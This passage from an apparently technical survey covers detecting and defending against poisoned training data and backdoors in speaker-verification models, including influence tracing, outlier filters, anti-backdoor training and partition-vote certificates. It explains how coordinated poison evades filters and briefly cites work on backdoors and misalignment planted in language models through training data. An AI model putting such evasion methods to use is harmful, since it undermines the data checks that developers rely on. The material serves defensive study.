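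Five poisoned recordings among 180 would still be easy to find this way, since each would have 35 times the influence of a clean one. A poisoned group can be much harder to find when it affects a yes-or-no decision rather than an average. If 250 recordings teach a network to accept a trigger, the network will probably still accept it if any one of them is removed from the training data.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the usual first-order influence estimate can be inaccurate when a whole group of training samples is removed, because the model's weights then change a lot. They add a second-order term, which brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining for linear models.

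### TracIn

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimate influence by following the training process, which avoids the Hessian. When training takes a step of size η on sample z, the weights move by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the test recording by η∇L(z)·∇L(test), which is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. Their method, TracIn, adds up these reductions over all the steps that used z.

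Real training processes many samples per step, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption of one sample per step unrealistic. Saving the network after every step would also take too much storage. The practical version saves the weights θ_t at selected checkpoints and computes the gradients of all training samples at each one:

TracIn(z) = Σ_t η_t ∇L(z, θ_t) · ∇L(test, θ_t)

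A positive score means that training on z pushed the model toward the answer, which is the opposite of the influence function's sign convention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

The checkpoint version has the advantage of giving two copies of the same recording the same score, because they have the same gradient at a checkpoint. The original sum can give them very different scores if they were in different batches and the loss changed in between.

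### Why gradient size must be normalised

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed that these methods can miss even obvious poison. They trained networks on 10,000 photographs to tell frogs from aeroplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes to the training data. These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros split them about evenly between the two classes. The added zeros had therefore caused the decision, but Hammoudeh and Lowd tried four existing methods and none consistently ranked those zeros among the five most influential samples.

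This happens because a sample's gradient shrinks as the network fits it better. For the classification loss −S_y + log Σ exp(S_k), the slope with respect to the labelled speaker's score S_y is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that label, so the slope approaches 0 as p approaches 1. A network learns a simple, repeated pattern such as a trigger quickly and confidently, so poisoned samples end up with tiny gradients. The losses of the handwritten zeros were often several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs.

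Suppose a poisoned recording has p = 0.999 and its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the test recording's gradient, while a difficult clean recording has p = 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.05. If the gradients differ in size only through the factor 1 − p, the poisoned recording scores 0.001 · 0.9 = 0.0009 and the clean one scores 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.025. The clean recording ranks far higher, although it has almost nothing to do with the decision.

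Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, which leaves only the direction:

GAS(z) = Σ_t η_t cos(∇L(z, θ_t), ∇L(test, θ_t))

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. In the example, the scores become 0.9 and 0.05. On the photographs, normalising improved the ranking of the zeros by up to 25 times on the measure used. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions a related reason for normalising, which is that outliers with very large gradients get exaggerated influence scores.

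### Finding both the attacked decision and its poison

The same scores can help a developer who has many decisions to check and doesn't know which of them an attacker caused. Most decisions depend weakly on a great many samples. An attacked decision also depends strongly on a small set of them, the poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd's procedure, called FIT, uses this difference:

1. Compute the GAS score of every training sample for each decision under review.
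2. For each decision, subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort.
3. Rank the decisions by their κ-th largest standardised score (the tenth largest in most experiments). One odd training sample then can't raise an alarm by itself.
4. For the most suspicious decision, remove the training samples with extreme scores and retrain. Repeat until the decision changes.

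They tested this on four attacks, one of which used speech. The speech network recognised spoken digits from 0 to 9 and was trained on 3,000 clean recordings plus 21 to 28 poisoned ones. A short burst of white noise at the start of a recording made the network classify the spoken digit as the next one.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well each method ranked the poison. It equals 1 if every poisoned recording ranks above every clean one and would be about 0.01 for a random order. GAS averaged 0.98, the influence function 0.70 and the checkpoint version of TracIn 0.64. When FIT was used to find the ten attacked decisions among 230, it scored between 0.92 and 1 on the same measure, depending on the digits. The table shows how much data the clean-up removed in each of the four attacks.

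| Attack | Poisoned samples | Success before clean-up | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, noise trigger | 21–28 (about 1%) | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Photographs, faint trigger | 150 (1.5%) | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Film reviews, one chosen error | 50 (0.07%) | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, clean-label, one chosen error | 50 (0.2%) | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

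After the clean-up, the attack never succeeded on the decision under investigation, because the procedure continues until that decision changes. The effect on other recordings is better evidence of how well the clean-up works. Cleaning up after a single misclassified digit reduced the attack's success on all recordings with the trigger from 100% to 4.7%, while accuracy on clean speech stayed at 97.7%. One incident can be enough to find nearly all the poisoned samples behind a backdoor, at least in a small model with ten possible answers.

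### Where the estimates fail

The influence function assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared its rankings of training samples with those from retraining a tiny network that classifies flowers. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. In another test, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 to 50 units. Deeper networks also did worse, and speaker networks are far larger than any of these.

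However, retraining may itself be an unreliable standard. Basu, Pope and Feizi found that on ImageNet, even the effects they measured by retraining could be noisy. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility unclear and examined how researchers validate the estimates. For an investigator, whether the poison ranks near the top matters more than the exact effect of removing one recording. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured that ranking directly, so their results are more relevant here than the low correlations.

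Their procedure may also miss an attack that uses fewer than κ poisoned samples, or one in which poison makes up around 10% of the data and is too common to look unusual. MasterKey and the 20-trigger attack by Fortier and colleagues both poisoned more than 10% of the data. Fortier and colleagues' one-target attack poisoned less than 1%, well within the range that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested.

An attacker can also try to make the poison look uninfluential. When Hammoudeh and Lowd added this goal to the clean-label image attack, its success rate fell only slightly, from 64.3% to 63.1%, and the quality of GAS's ranking fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The clean-up still corrected each decision, but for some pairs of classes it removed less than a quarter of the poison.

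Treating a correct decision as an attack can do more harm than the poison. When Hammoudeh and Lowd did this with an image that contained the trigger, the procedure kept deleting data until the model got the image wrong. It removed 28% to 51% of the clean training images, and accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a bank, this could happen if a customer disputes a login that was their own. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend that a person verify the correct answer first, and that the procedure stop for review once it has removed a set amount of data.

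### Influence-based defences in larger models

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies influence estimates to models that summarise text. The poison consists of misleading pairs, such as a positive document with a negative summary. The defence fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and averages each pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents. A second filter checks the meaning of the highest-ranked pairs, and the model unlearns the poisoned pairs through training that raises its loss on them. Calculating influence with DataInf, a fast approximation, takes under an hour on one GPU for a model with 400 million parameters. Speaker models built on w2v-BERT 2.0 are about 1.5 times that size, so model size alone shouldn't rule out such methods for speech.

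This defence doesn't need a suspicious decision, but it needs clean documents. It relies on poisoned pairs having unusually large influence because they force large changes to the weights. The handwritten zeros, however, had tiny gradients for much of the training. The type of poison may explain the difference. A negative summary of a positive document contradicts the pattern in the clean pairs, whereas a distinctive trigger is easy to learn alongside everything else. A noise or tone in a voice recording seems more like a distinctive trigger, so a developer who copied the summarisation method without normalising the gradients might miss the poison.

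*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence estimates to find the training text behind a language model's toxic output, then suppresses that text's effect during training instead of deleting it. Although it addresses toxic text in general rather than planted poison, the same approach could limit the effect on a speaker model of recordings that are suspected, but not proven, to be poisoned.

### From a wrong label to a wrong match

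Nobody appears to have published a test of influence estimates on speaker verification, so the following adaptation is inference. The wrong decision in verification is a match and not a label, so there is no test loss to trace. The natural replacement is the similarity score at login:

s(θ) = cos(f(x), v)

Koh and Liang's derivation allows this, because it works for any smooth function of the weights. Removing z changes the score by about (1/n)∇sᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). The counterpart of GAS is

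contribution of z to the match = −Σ_t η_t cos(∇s(θ_t), ∇L(z, θ_t))

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. A high value means that training on z moved the stranger's recording and the victim's voiceprint closer together, which can happen even if neither person is in the training set.

The voiceprint v also depends on the weights, so the developer has to recompute it at every checkpoint from the original enrolment recordings. A service that kept the voiceprint but not the recordings could still trace the decision through the finished network alone, treating v as fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results suggest that this would make the ranking less accurate. With only the final checkpoint, their ranking score for image backdoors was 0.86 to 0.999, compared with 0.98 to 1 with all checkpoints. For the clean-label attack, it was 0.60 to 0.84, compared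 with 0.89 to 0.96.

Under a classification loss, every utterance has its own loss term, so the formulas apply directly, but TracIn and GAS can miss an indirect effect. A mislabelled utterance also moves W_k, the vector stored for the speaker on its label, and W_k then affects the training updates from all of that speaker's other utterances. Because the login score doesn't depend on W_k, TracIn and GAS attribute this later effect to those other utterances. The influence function can capture it, because the Hessian describes how the weights depend on each other.

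When a loss compares utterances with each other, one utterance affects many terms. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) describes this problem for models that match images with text, where a sample appears in every term of its batch, both as a correct match and as a wrong one. In GE2E with ten utterances per speaker, removing a poisoned utterance x from the nine averaged to form a reference c moves c by (c − x)/8. The effect of the poison also depends on which other speakers were in the batch.

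*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) presents a general solution that compares the gradient of the whole loss with and without the sample, instead of changing the weight of one term. On survival analysis, networks and search ranking, the estimates closely resembled the results of retraining and were up to 1,000 times faster to compute. A developer of a speaker verification system could make the same comparison within each batch and average the results over many random batches to reduce the effect of chance.

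The stopping rule also needs to change. FIT stops as soon as the wrong decision changes, but a login score can fall just below the threshold while most of the poison is still in place. The trigger might then still work against other customers. It would be safer to continue until the score is typical of ordinary impostors.

The computation is heavy but feasible. Hammoudeh and Lowd needed about 43 minutes per decision for the spoken digits on an old graphics processor, or eight minutes each when they traced 20 decisions together. Tracing a decision through VoxCeleb2, with one checkpoint per pass through the data, would require about as many gradient calculations as training the model did. A bank that uses someone else's model usually has neither the checkpoints nor the training data, so it would have to send the login and enrolment recordings to the developer, which raises privacy problems.

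Before tracing a false acceptance, an investigator should rule out simpler causes. The attacker may have replaced enrolment recordings, or the two voices may just be similar. A system with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 makes such errors even without poisoning. Tracing a few ordinary false acceptances for comparison would help, because the influence on them should be spread thinly over many training speakers.

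It also makes sense to add up the scores by video or uploader. Recordings from the same attacker can mask each other when scored individually, but their total should still stand out if the attacker used few accounts. A suspicious group isn't proof of an attack, because a trace could also lead to a deliberate watermark. *CBW* (2025) proposes that owners of speech datasets plant a backdoor to reveal unauthorised use. Such a dataset would be useful for a first test of the method, because its owner knows which recordings carry the watermark.

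## Filtering a training set before and during training

Influence estimates start from a wrong decision made by a trained model. A developer about to train on a million web recordings has no such decision yet and would prefer to remove poisoned samples first. The simplest approach is sanitisation, discarding or down-weighting samples that look suspicious. It works fairly well against accidental errors, but an attacker can choose samples that pass the filter.

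### Removing samples far from their class centre

A basic filter computes the average μ_y of all samples with label y and discards samples that are too far from it:

keep (x, y) if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this the sphere defence. For two classes, they combine it with a "slab" that measures distance only along the line between the two centres:

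keep (x, y) if |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| ≤ s_y

The slab defence catches samples that are at a normal distance from their own class's centre but lie towards or beyond the other class, where they do the most damage. For speech, x would be an embedding and y the labelled speaker, so the sphere defence amounts to requiring a minimum similarity to that speaker's average embedding.

Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't show how it would do against a cleverer one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that passes the filter. Suppose the attacker adds εn poisoned samples to n clean ones, and let F be the set of all samples the filter accepts. For any model θ, define

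U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε · (largest loss of θ on any sample in F)

Poison adds the most loss to a fixed model θ when it consists of εn copies of the accepted sample with the highest loss, so the total loss divided by n is at most U(θ). Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss divided by n is also at most U(θ), for any θ. Its loss on the clean data alone is no larger, because losses are never negative. The developer can therefore search for the θ with the smallest U(θ) and use that value as the limit.

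For example, suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of 0.2 on the worst accepted sample. With 30% poison, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.09. If the filter accepted a sample with a loss of 5, the limit from this model would be 1.53.

The limit is approximate. It assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter discards few important clean samples. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which is true for the support vector machines in the experiments but not necessarily for a neural network.

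Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. On two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review has 89,527 features, one per word, and many are irrelevant to whether the review is positive. The attacker can use these to build harmful samples that the filter accepts.

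A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. With 5% poison or less, the two image tasks were still safe. With 30%, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs, because the poison moved the centres, which rotated the slab.

Calculating the centres from trusted data prevents this, but it isn't always enough. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses sphere and slab filters of this kind for a model that keeps learning from new samples. Under some conditions, no amount of poison can produce the model the attacker wants, but under others the attacker can get as close to it as they like, and the number of poisoned samples needed grows only logarithmically with the precision.

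For speaker verification, the limit has a more basic problem. It covers the average loss on ordinary data, which can be low in a backdoored model, so even a valid limit wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

### How coordinated poison defeated five filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past five common filters. The table shows what each filter removes and why the poison passes it.

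| Filter | Samples it removes | Why the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Centre distance | Far from the class average | The attacker keeps within the permitted distance |
| Slab | Far from the class average along the line between the classes | The attacker keeps within the permitted distance |
| Loss | Badly fitted by a model trained on all the data | Clustered poison gives the model more reason to fit it |
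| Singular value decomposition | Outside the main directions in which the data varies | Clustered poison can become part of a main direction |
| Nearest neighbours | Far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The nearest neighbours are also poison |

Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, while the attacker added poison equal to only 3% of the clean data. A perfect filter could have removed all of it. An attack had to work against every filter, so the table below gives the error under whichever filter did best. The models were linear classifiers.

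| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or normal e-mail | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Digit 1 or 7 | 1% | Almost unchanged |

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters work.

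An attacker loses little by clustering the poisoned samples. Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, anything an attacker can achieve with many different poisoned samples can also be achieved with copies of just two, one per class. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

In two of the attacks, the attacker also starts by choosing a bad model for the developer to end up with, then looks for samples that this model fits well. If the attack works, the poison has already corrupted the model that the loss filter relies on, so the poisoned samples have a low loss when the developer runs the filter.

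The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the developer trained with a different algorithm or loss function, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other filters didn't. A stronger penalty on large weights limits the effect of any single sample, but it often increased the damage because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data.

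These attacks raise the overall error rate of small linear models, and the developer of a speaker model would notice an increase that large. But the weakness they exploit is also relevant to backdoors. Outlier filters detect isolated samples, and if an attacker uploads ten videos with the same odd sound, those samples resemble each other. An attacker who can test samples against the filter has a further advantage. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data for language models can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

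### Filters for accidental label errors in speech

Speaker researchers already filter their data, because automatic labelling sometimes puts the wrong name on a recording. Qin and colleagues use a version of the centre-distance filter:

1. Train a speaker network on the whole dataset.
2. Compute the embedding of every utterance.
3. Compare each utterance with the same speaker's utterances from other videos.
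4. Discard utterances whose average cosine similarity is below a threshold, and repeat until few fall below it.

Leaving out the utterance's own video also helps against poison, because the recordings in a bad video can't raise each other's scores. Suppose a speaker has 24 videos of equal length, and assume as before that recordings have a cosine of 0.7 if they come from the same person and 0.1 otherwise. If one video contains a stranger, the stranger's utterances score 0.10, compared with 0.67 for the speaker's. With six such videos, the scores are 0.23 and 0.54. They become equal only when the stranger is in half the videos. Training on the wrong labels narrows the gap, but ordinary speech under the wrong name should still be fairly easy to find.

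Cleaning VoxCeleb2 this way lowered the equal error rate of Qin and colleagues' main model from 0.675% to 0.643%, a relative reduction of about 5%. Better filters for accidental errors probably can't reduce the rate much further on this dataset, because few such errors remain.

Other methods keep the doubtful recordings and try to limit their effect. One is to give each speaker several centres, an idea from *Sub-center ArcFace*, a method for training face recognition on noisy web images. The classification loss normally compares an utterance with one stored vector W_k per speaker. With several vectors W_k1, W_k2 and so on, the score becomes

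S_k = s · (the largest of cos(f(x), W_k1), cos(f(x), W_k2), …)

Mislabelled recordings can then cluster around a minor centre without shifting the main one, and the developer can later discard the minor centres and the recordings near them. Triggered recordings might also form a minor group. But in Fortier and colleagues' one-target attack, about 98% of the segments under the target's label were poisoned, so the main centre would represent the poisoned segments and the developer would discard the real speaker's recordings.

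Relabelling replaces a doubtful label with the network's prediction, or with a mixture of the two. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method that finds errors using both a sample's neighbours and its position in the whole dataset, then estimates the correct label from the sample and its current label. The paper reports up to 58% better precision in correcting labels than earlier methods, and up to 6% better performance on the final task. Relabelling can fail on web speech because the real speaker may be an interviewer who isn't in the dataset under any name. No available label is then correct, so deleting the recording is safer.

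The choice of training loss also affects how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. *Exploring Binary Classification Loss For Speaker Verification* (2023) randomly changed 30% of the labels before training. Accuracy fell much less with SphereFace2, a loss that treats each training speaker as a separate yes-or-no question, than with AAM-softmax, a standard classification loss with a margin. This is encouraging for accidental errors, but it may not hold for poisoning, because an attacker's wrong labels all train the network to follow the same rule, while random labels conflict with each other.

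### Poison that the network learns too quickly

Many filters for label errors flag examples with a high training loss. A mislabelled recording conflicts with the rest of the data, so the network fits it late or not at all. But recordings with a trigger can have an unusually low loss, because networks learn triggers quickly.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A filter that discards the samples with the highest loss would keep most of these images and slightly increase their share of the remaining data.

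Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), uses this speed to find the poison:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, train normally on samples with a loss above 0.5. If a sample's loss is below 0.5, reverse the update to push the loss up again.
2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the whole dataset for 60 passes to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, train the network to have a high loss on the samples set aside, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

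The reversed updates keep the loss of clean samples near the threshold, while the network learns poisoned samples so fast that their loss falls well below it. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a simple image trigger, all of the images set aside were poisoned, compared with 26% without the reversed updates.

The next table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on road signs and four on the ImageNet subset. The accuracy columns are for training on data without poison, so they show how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

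| Dataset | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, ABL | Accuracy without poison, normal training | Accuracy without poison, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Road signs | 99.4% | 7.3% | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.6% | 6.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |

This result requires unlearning. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the 1% and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time, because the remaining images contained more than enough poison. A filter that removes only poisoned data can therefore still fail to stop the attack if it misses too much of the poison.

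ABL did worse against triggers spread over the whole image. When the trigger was a second image blended into the first, the attack still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers resemble patterns that also occur in clean photographs. A trigger that sounds like traffic or room echo might be hard to isolate in speech for the same reason.

A developer would have to change several settings for speaker data. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 with ten labels but 8.7 with 5,994 labels, before margins and scaling, so 0.5 may be a poor loss threshold. The number of samples set aside is a bigger problem. One percent of VoxCeleb2 is about 10,900 utterances. If an attacker had altered 250 utterances, at least 97% of those set aside would be clean, and the last step would train the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues' main tests had at least as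 many poisoned samples as samples set aside.

ABL also assumes that the trigger belongs to one target label. MasterKey's voice appears under every speaker's name, so the network would learn it slowly, and ABL would probably treat the poisoned samples as clean.

### Which filter should catch which poison

The table gives the results we expect if the reasoning above holds for speech. Nobody appears to have tested these filters side by side on poisoned speaker data.

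| Poison | Filters for wrong labels | Filters for fast learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech under the wrong name | Should catch it | Should miss it |
| A trigger under one wrong name | Should miss it once the network has learned the trigger | Should catch it if there is enough of it |
| One voice under every name | May catch it, since its loss stays high | Should miss it |
| A trigger under the correct name | Should miss it, since the voice fits the label | Uncertain |

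The last entry is uncertain. ABL reduced the success rate of two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 0.1%, but those attacks poisoned 10% of the data and had one target label. In speech, the speaker's voice would still be audible in the altered recordings, and a model could use it to predict the label without the trigger.

Qin and colleagues' comparison between videos could catch more triggered recordings filed under one wrong name if developers calculated the similarities with a different network. A network trained on the poisoned data has learned to place these recordings near the target speaker, but one that was never trained on the trigger should still recognise the original voice and place them elsewhere, unless the trigger drowns out the voice. The second network must not be trained on the same poisoned data, which can be hard to ensure because so many public models use VoxCeleb2.

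### Finding a small set that is certainly clean

Some defences work only if the developer has a few samples that are known to be clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when these trusted samples include poison. One detector found 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean examples, but 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for repairing backdoored models normally reduced the attack's success rate to 12.6%, but the rate was 81.8% when there were eight poisoned images among 1,000 trusted ones.

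Manual checking doesn't reliably catch poisoned samples. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each one a set of 1,000 small photographs, 10% of them poisoned. The experts found about 92% of the images that had only a wrong label and 89% of those that were also altered. They missed over 86% of the altered images with correct labels, which was barely better than guessing. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Listeners might notice an audible click or tone more easily, but they would find labels harder to check, since most people can't confirm the identity of thousands of unfamiliar voices.

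Meta-Sift selects clean samples automatically. It assumes that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned samples, because they follow different rules. It therefore looks for the split of the dataset that gives a model trained on one part the highest loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so a small network assigns each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. Meta-Sift repeats this with several networks and randomly altered copies of the samples, combines the weights and keeps the highest-scoring samples from each class.

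The method needs only a small clean set, so it can reject many good samples. Zeng and colleagues report that the sets it selected contained no poison under a wide range of attacks on images. Several older filters selected worse sets than random choice did.

Random selection of clean data compares better with filtering when poison is rare. In one comparison of older filters, 10% to 33% of the samples in the attacked class were poisoned. If 0.1% of a speech dataset is poisoned, a random set of 100 utterances has a 90% chance of being entirely clean, but a set of 1,000 has only a 37% chance. In speaker verification, a developer could also pay a few hundred volunteers to record trusted speech, because the network must handle speakers outside its training set. This option is usually unavailable in image classification. The recordings wouldn't help with defences that need clean examples for each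 training speaker.

### Why most flagged recordings are innocent

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 utterances, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter flags 95% of the poisoned utterances and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.9% of the flagged recordings are poison. In general, if π is the poisoned share, r the share of poison caught and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged recordings that are really poisoned is

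πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

For half the flagged recordings to be poison, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%, more than 50 times lower than in the example. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of flagged recordings that are poison.

Deleting everything the filter flags may still be reasonable, since the developer keeps 95% of the clean data. Whether this stops the attack depends on whether the 50 remaining poisoned recordings are enough for it to work. Li and colleagues note that some strong image attacks succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned samples, fewer than Souly and colleagues needed on language models. Diluting the remaining poison with more clean data isn't safe either. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean, contrasting data can turn poison that has little effect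 alone into a hidden backdoor.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is a bigger problem if the developer wants to investigate an attack. Listening to all 50,900 flagged recordings, at eight seconds each, would take 113 hours. If a second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, using both would cut the list to about 3,400 recordings, 27% of them poisoned. But the two filters would probably share many mistakes, because most filters treat whispered recordings as unusual. The developer would also have to keep every recording that only one filter flagged, leaving about 98 poisoned recordings in the dataset.

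Grouping the flagged recordings by uploader may be more productive. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest account with 89 recordings would have four or five flagged on average. An account of that size with 60 flagged recordings deserves a closer look, though a bad microphone could also be the cause.

### Whose recordings the filter discards

The 49,950 clean recordings that the filter discards wouldn't be a random sample. Shen and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged whispering and laughing. A verification system will encounter some speech of this kind, and it can't learn to handle it if a filter has removed the examples.

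Filters may also wrongly discard recordings of rare accents, depending on how they work. A filter that compares each recording with the speaker's own average shouldn't penalise an accent present in all their recordings, but it is more likely to discard data from someone who speaks two languages or changes accent between a formal interview and a chat with friends. Filters that compare recordings with the whole dataset could remove consistent accents too. So could filters that discard recordings with a high loss early in training, because the network learns common kinds of speech first.

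An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of speakers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of 999,000 clean utterances. If 20,000 of those utterances come from speakers with a rare accent and the filter flags 20% of them, that group loses 4,000 recordings, while the rate for everyone else is only 4.7%. Repeated filtering could widen the gap, because each new network trains on fewer examples of the accent and may fit the remaining ones worse.

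Developers can check for this by comparing removal rates across languages, accents, sexes and recording conditions, where they have that information. They should also measure each group's equal error rate before and after filtering, because an improvement on VoxCeleb1-O could coincide with more errors for groups that are rare in that test. If one group loses far more data than others, developers can reduce the weight of its suspicious recordings instead of deleting them. The network can then still learn from these voices, but also from any poisoned recordings among them.

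## Training methods with guarantees, and the theoretical limits of detection

A filter can only remove the poisoned recordings it detects, and the ones it misses may be enough to plant a backdoor. Another approach leaves the poisoned recordings in the training data and limits how many decisions they can change. If few enough recordings are poisoned, this gives a mathematical guarantee about an individual decision, regardless of what the trigger sounds like or whether the labels are correct.

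### One model per part, and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, here a number that depends only on that sample, and use it to assign the sample to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and output the most common answer.

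Adding or removing one sample changes one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. For this to hold, the same part must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed. They also calculate the image normalisation constants separately for each part, because constants from the whole dataset would let a single sample affect every model.

If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the decision stays the same as long as the attacker changes no more than

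⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

votes, where t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This number is the decision's certificate. Unlike the 2017 limit on average loss, it applies to one particular input.

In speaker verification, each of 50 models would have its own voiceprint and threshold, and would vote to accept or reject the login. Suppose 38 models reject an impostor, 12 accept, and the system rejects on a tie. If the attacker changes 13 votes, the result is a 25–25 tie and the system still rejects the impostor. With a fourteenth changed vote, it accepts. A genuine customer accepted by 38 models has a certificate of only 12 changed votes, because a thirteenth would produce a tie and the system would reject the customer.

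A bank could make it harder for an attacker to let in an impostor, but easier to lock out a customer, by requiring more than a majority. If it required 40 acceptances, the attacker would have to change 28 votes to let in the same impostor, but only six to lock out a customer whom 45 models accept.

Thirteen votes guarantee the decision against 13 added or removed recordings, but only six altered ones. Altering a recording can change its hash, which may move it from one part of the training data to another and so affect two models. Each alteration counts only once if the comparison is with models trained without the altered recordings, because it is then just one addition. This version guarantees the same decision as if the developer had found and deleted the poison.

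*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers recordings with a trigger, assuming the trigger doesn't work on clean models. That assumption can fail in speaker verification, as it did for the two unpoisoned networks that accepted MasterKey's voice as a match for many people.

### Accuracy against certificate size

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs. The median certificate is the number of added or removed training images that at least half of the test images provably withstand.

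| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts. Each model then has less data to train on, and on the two harder tasks the extra parts lowered both accuracy and the certificate. With 1,000 parts, the vote classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so there is no median certificate. The best median certificate on CIFAR-10 was nine images, or 0.018% of the training set.

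A second version assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from the whole dataset without labels, and only the labels have to stay separate. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate and had a median certificate of 392 wrong labels. It wouldn't protect against a YouTube uploader who alters the audio.

### Improvements up to 2026

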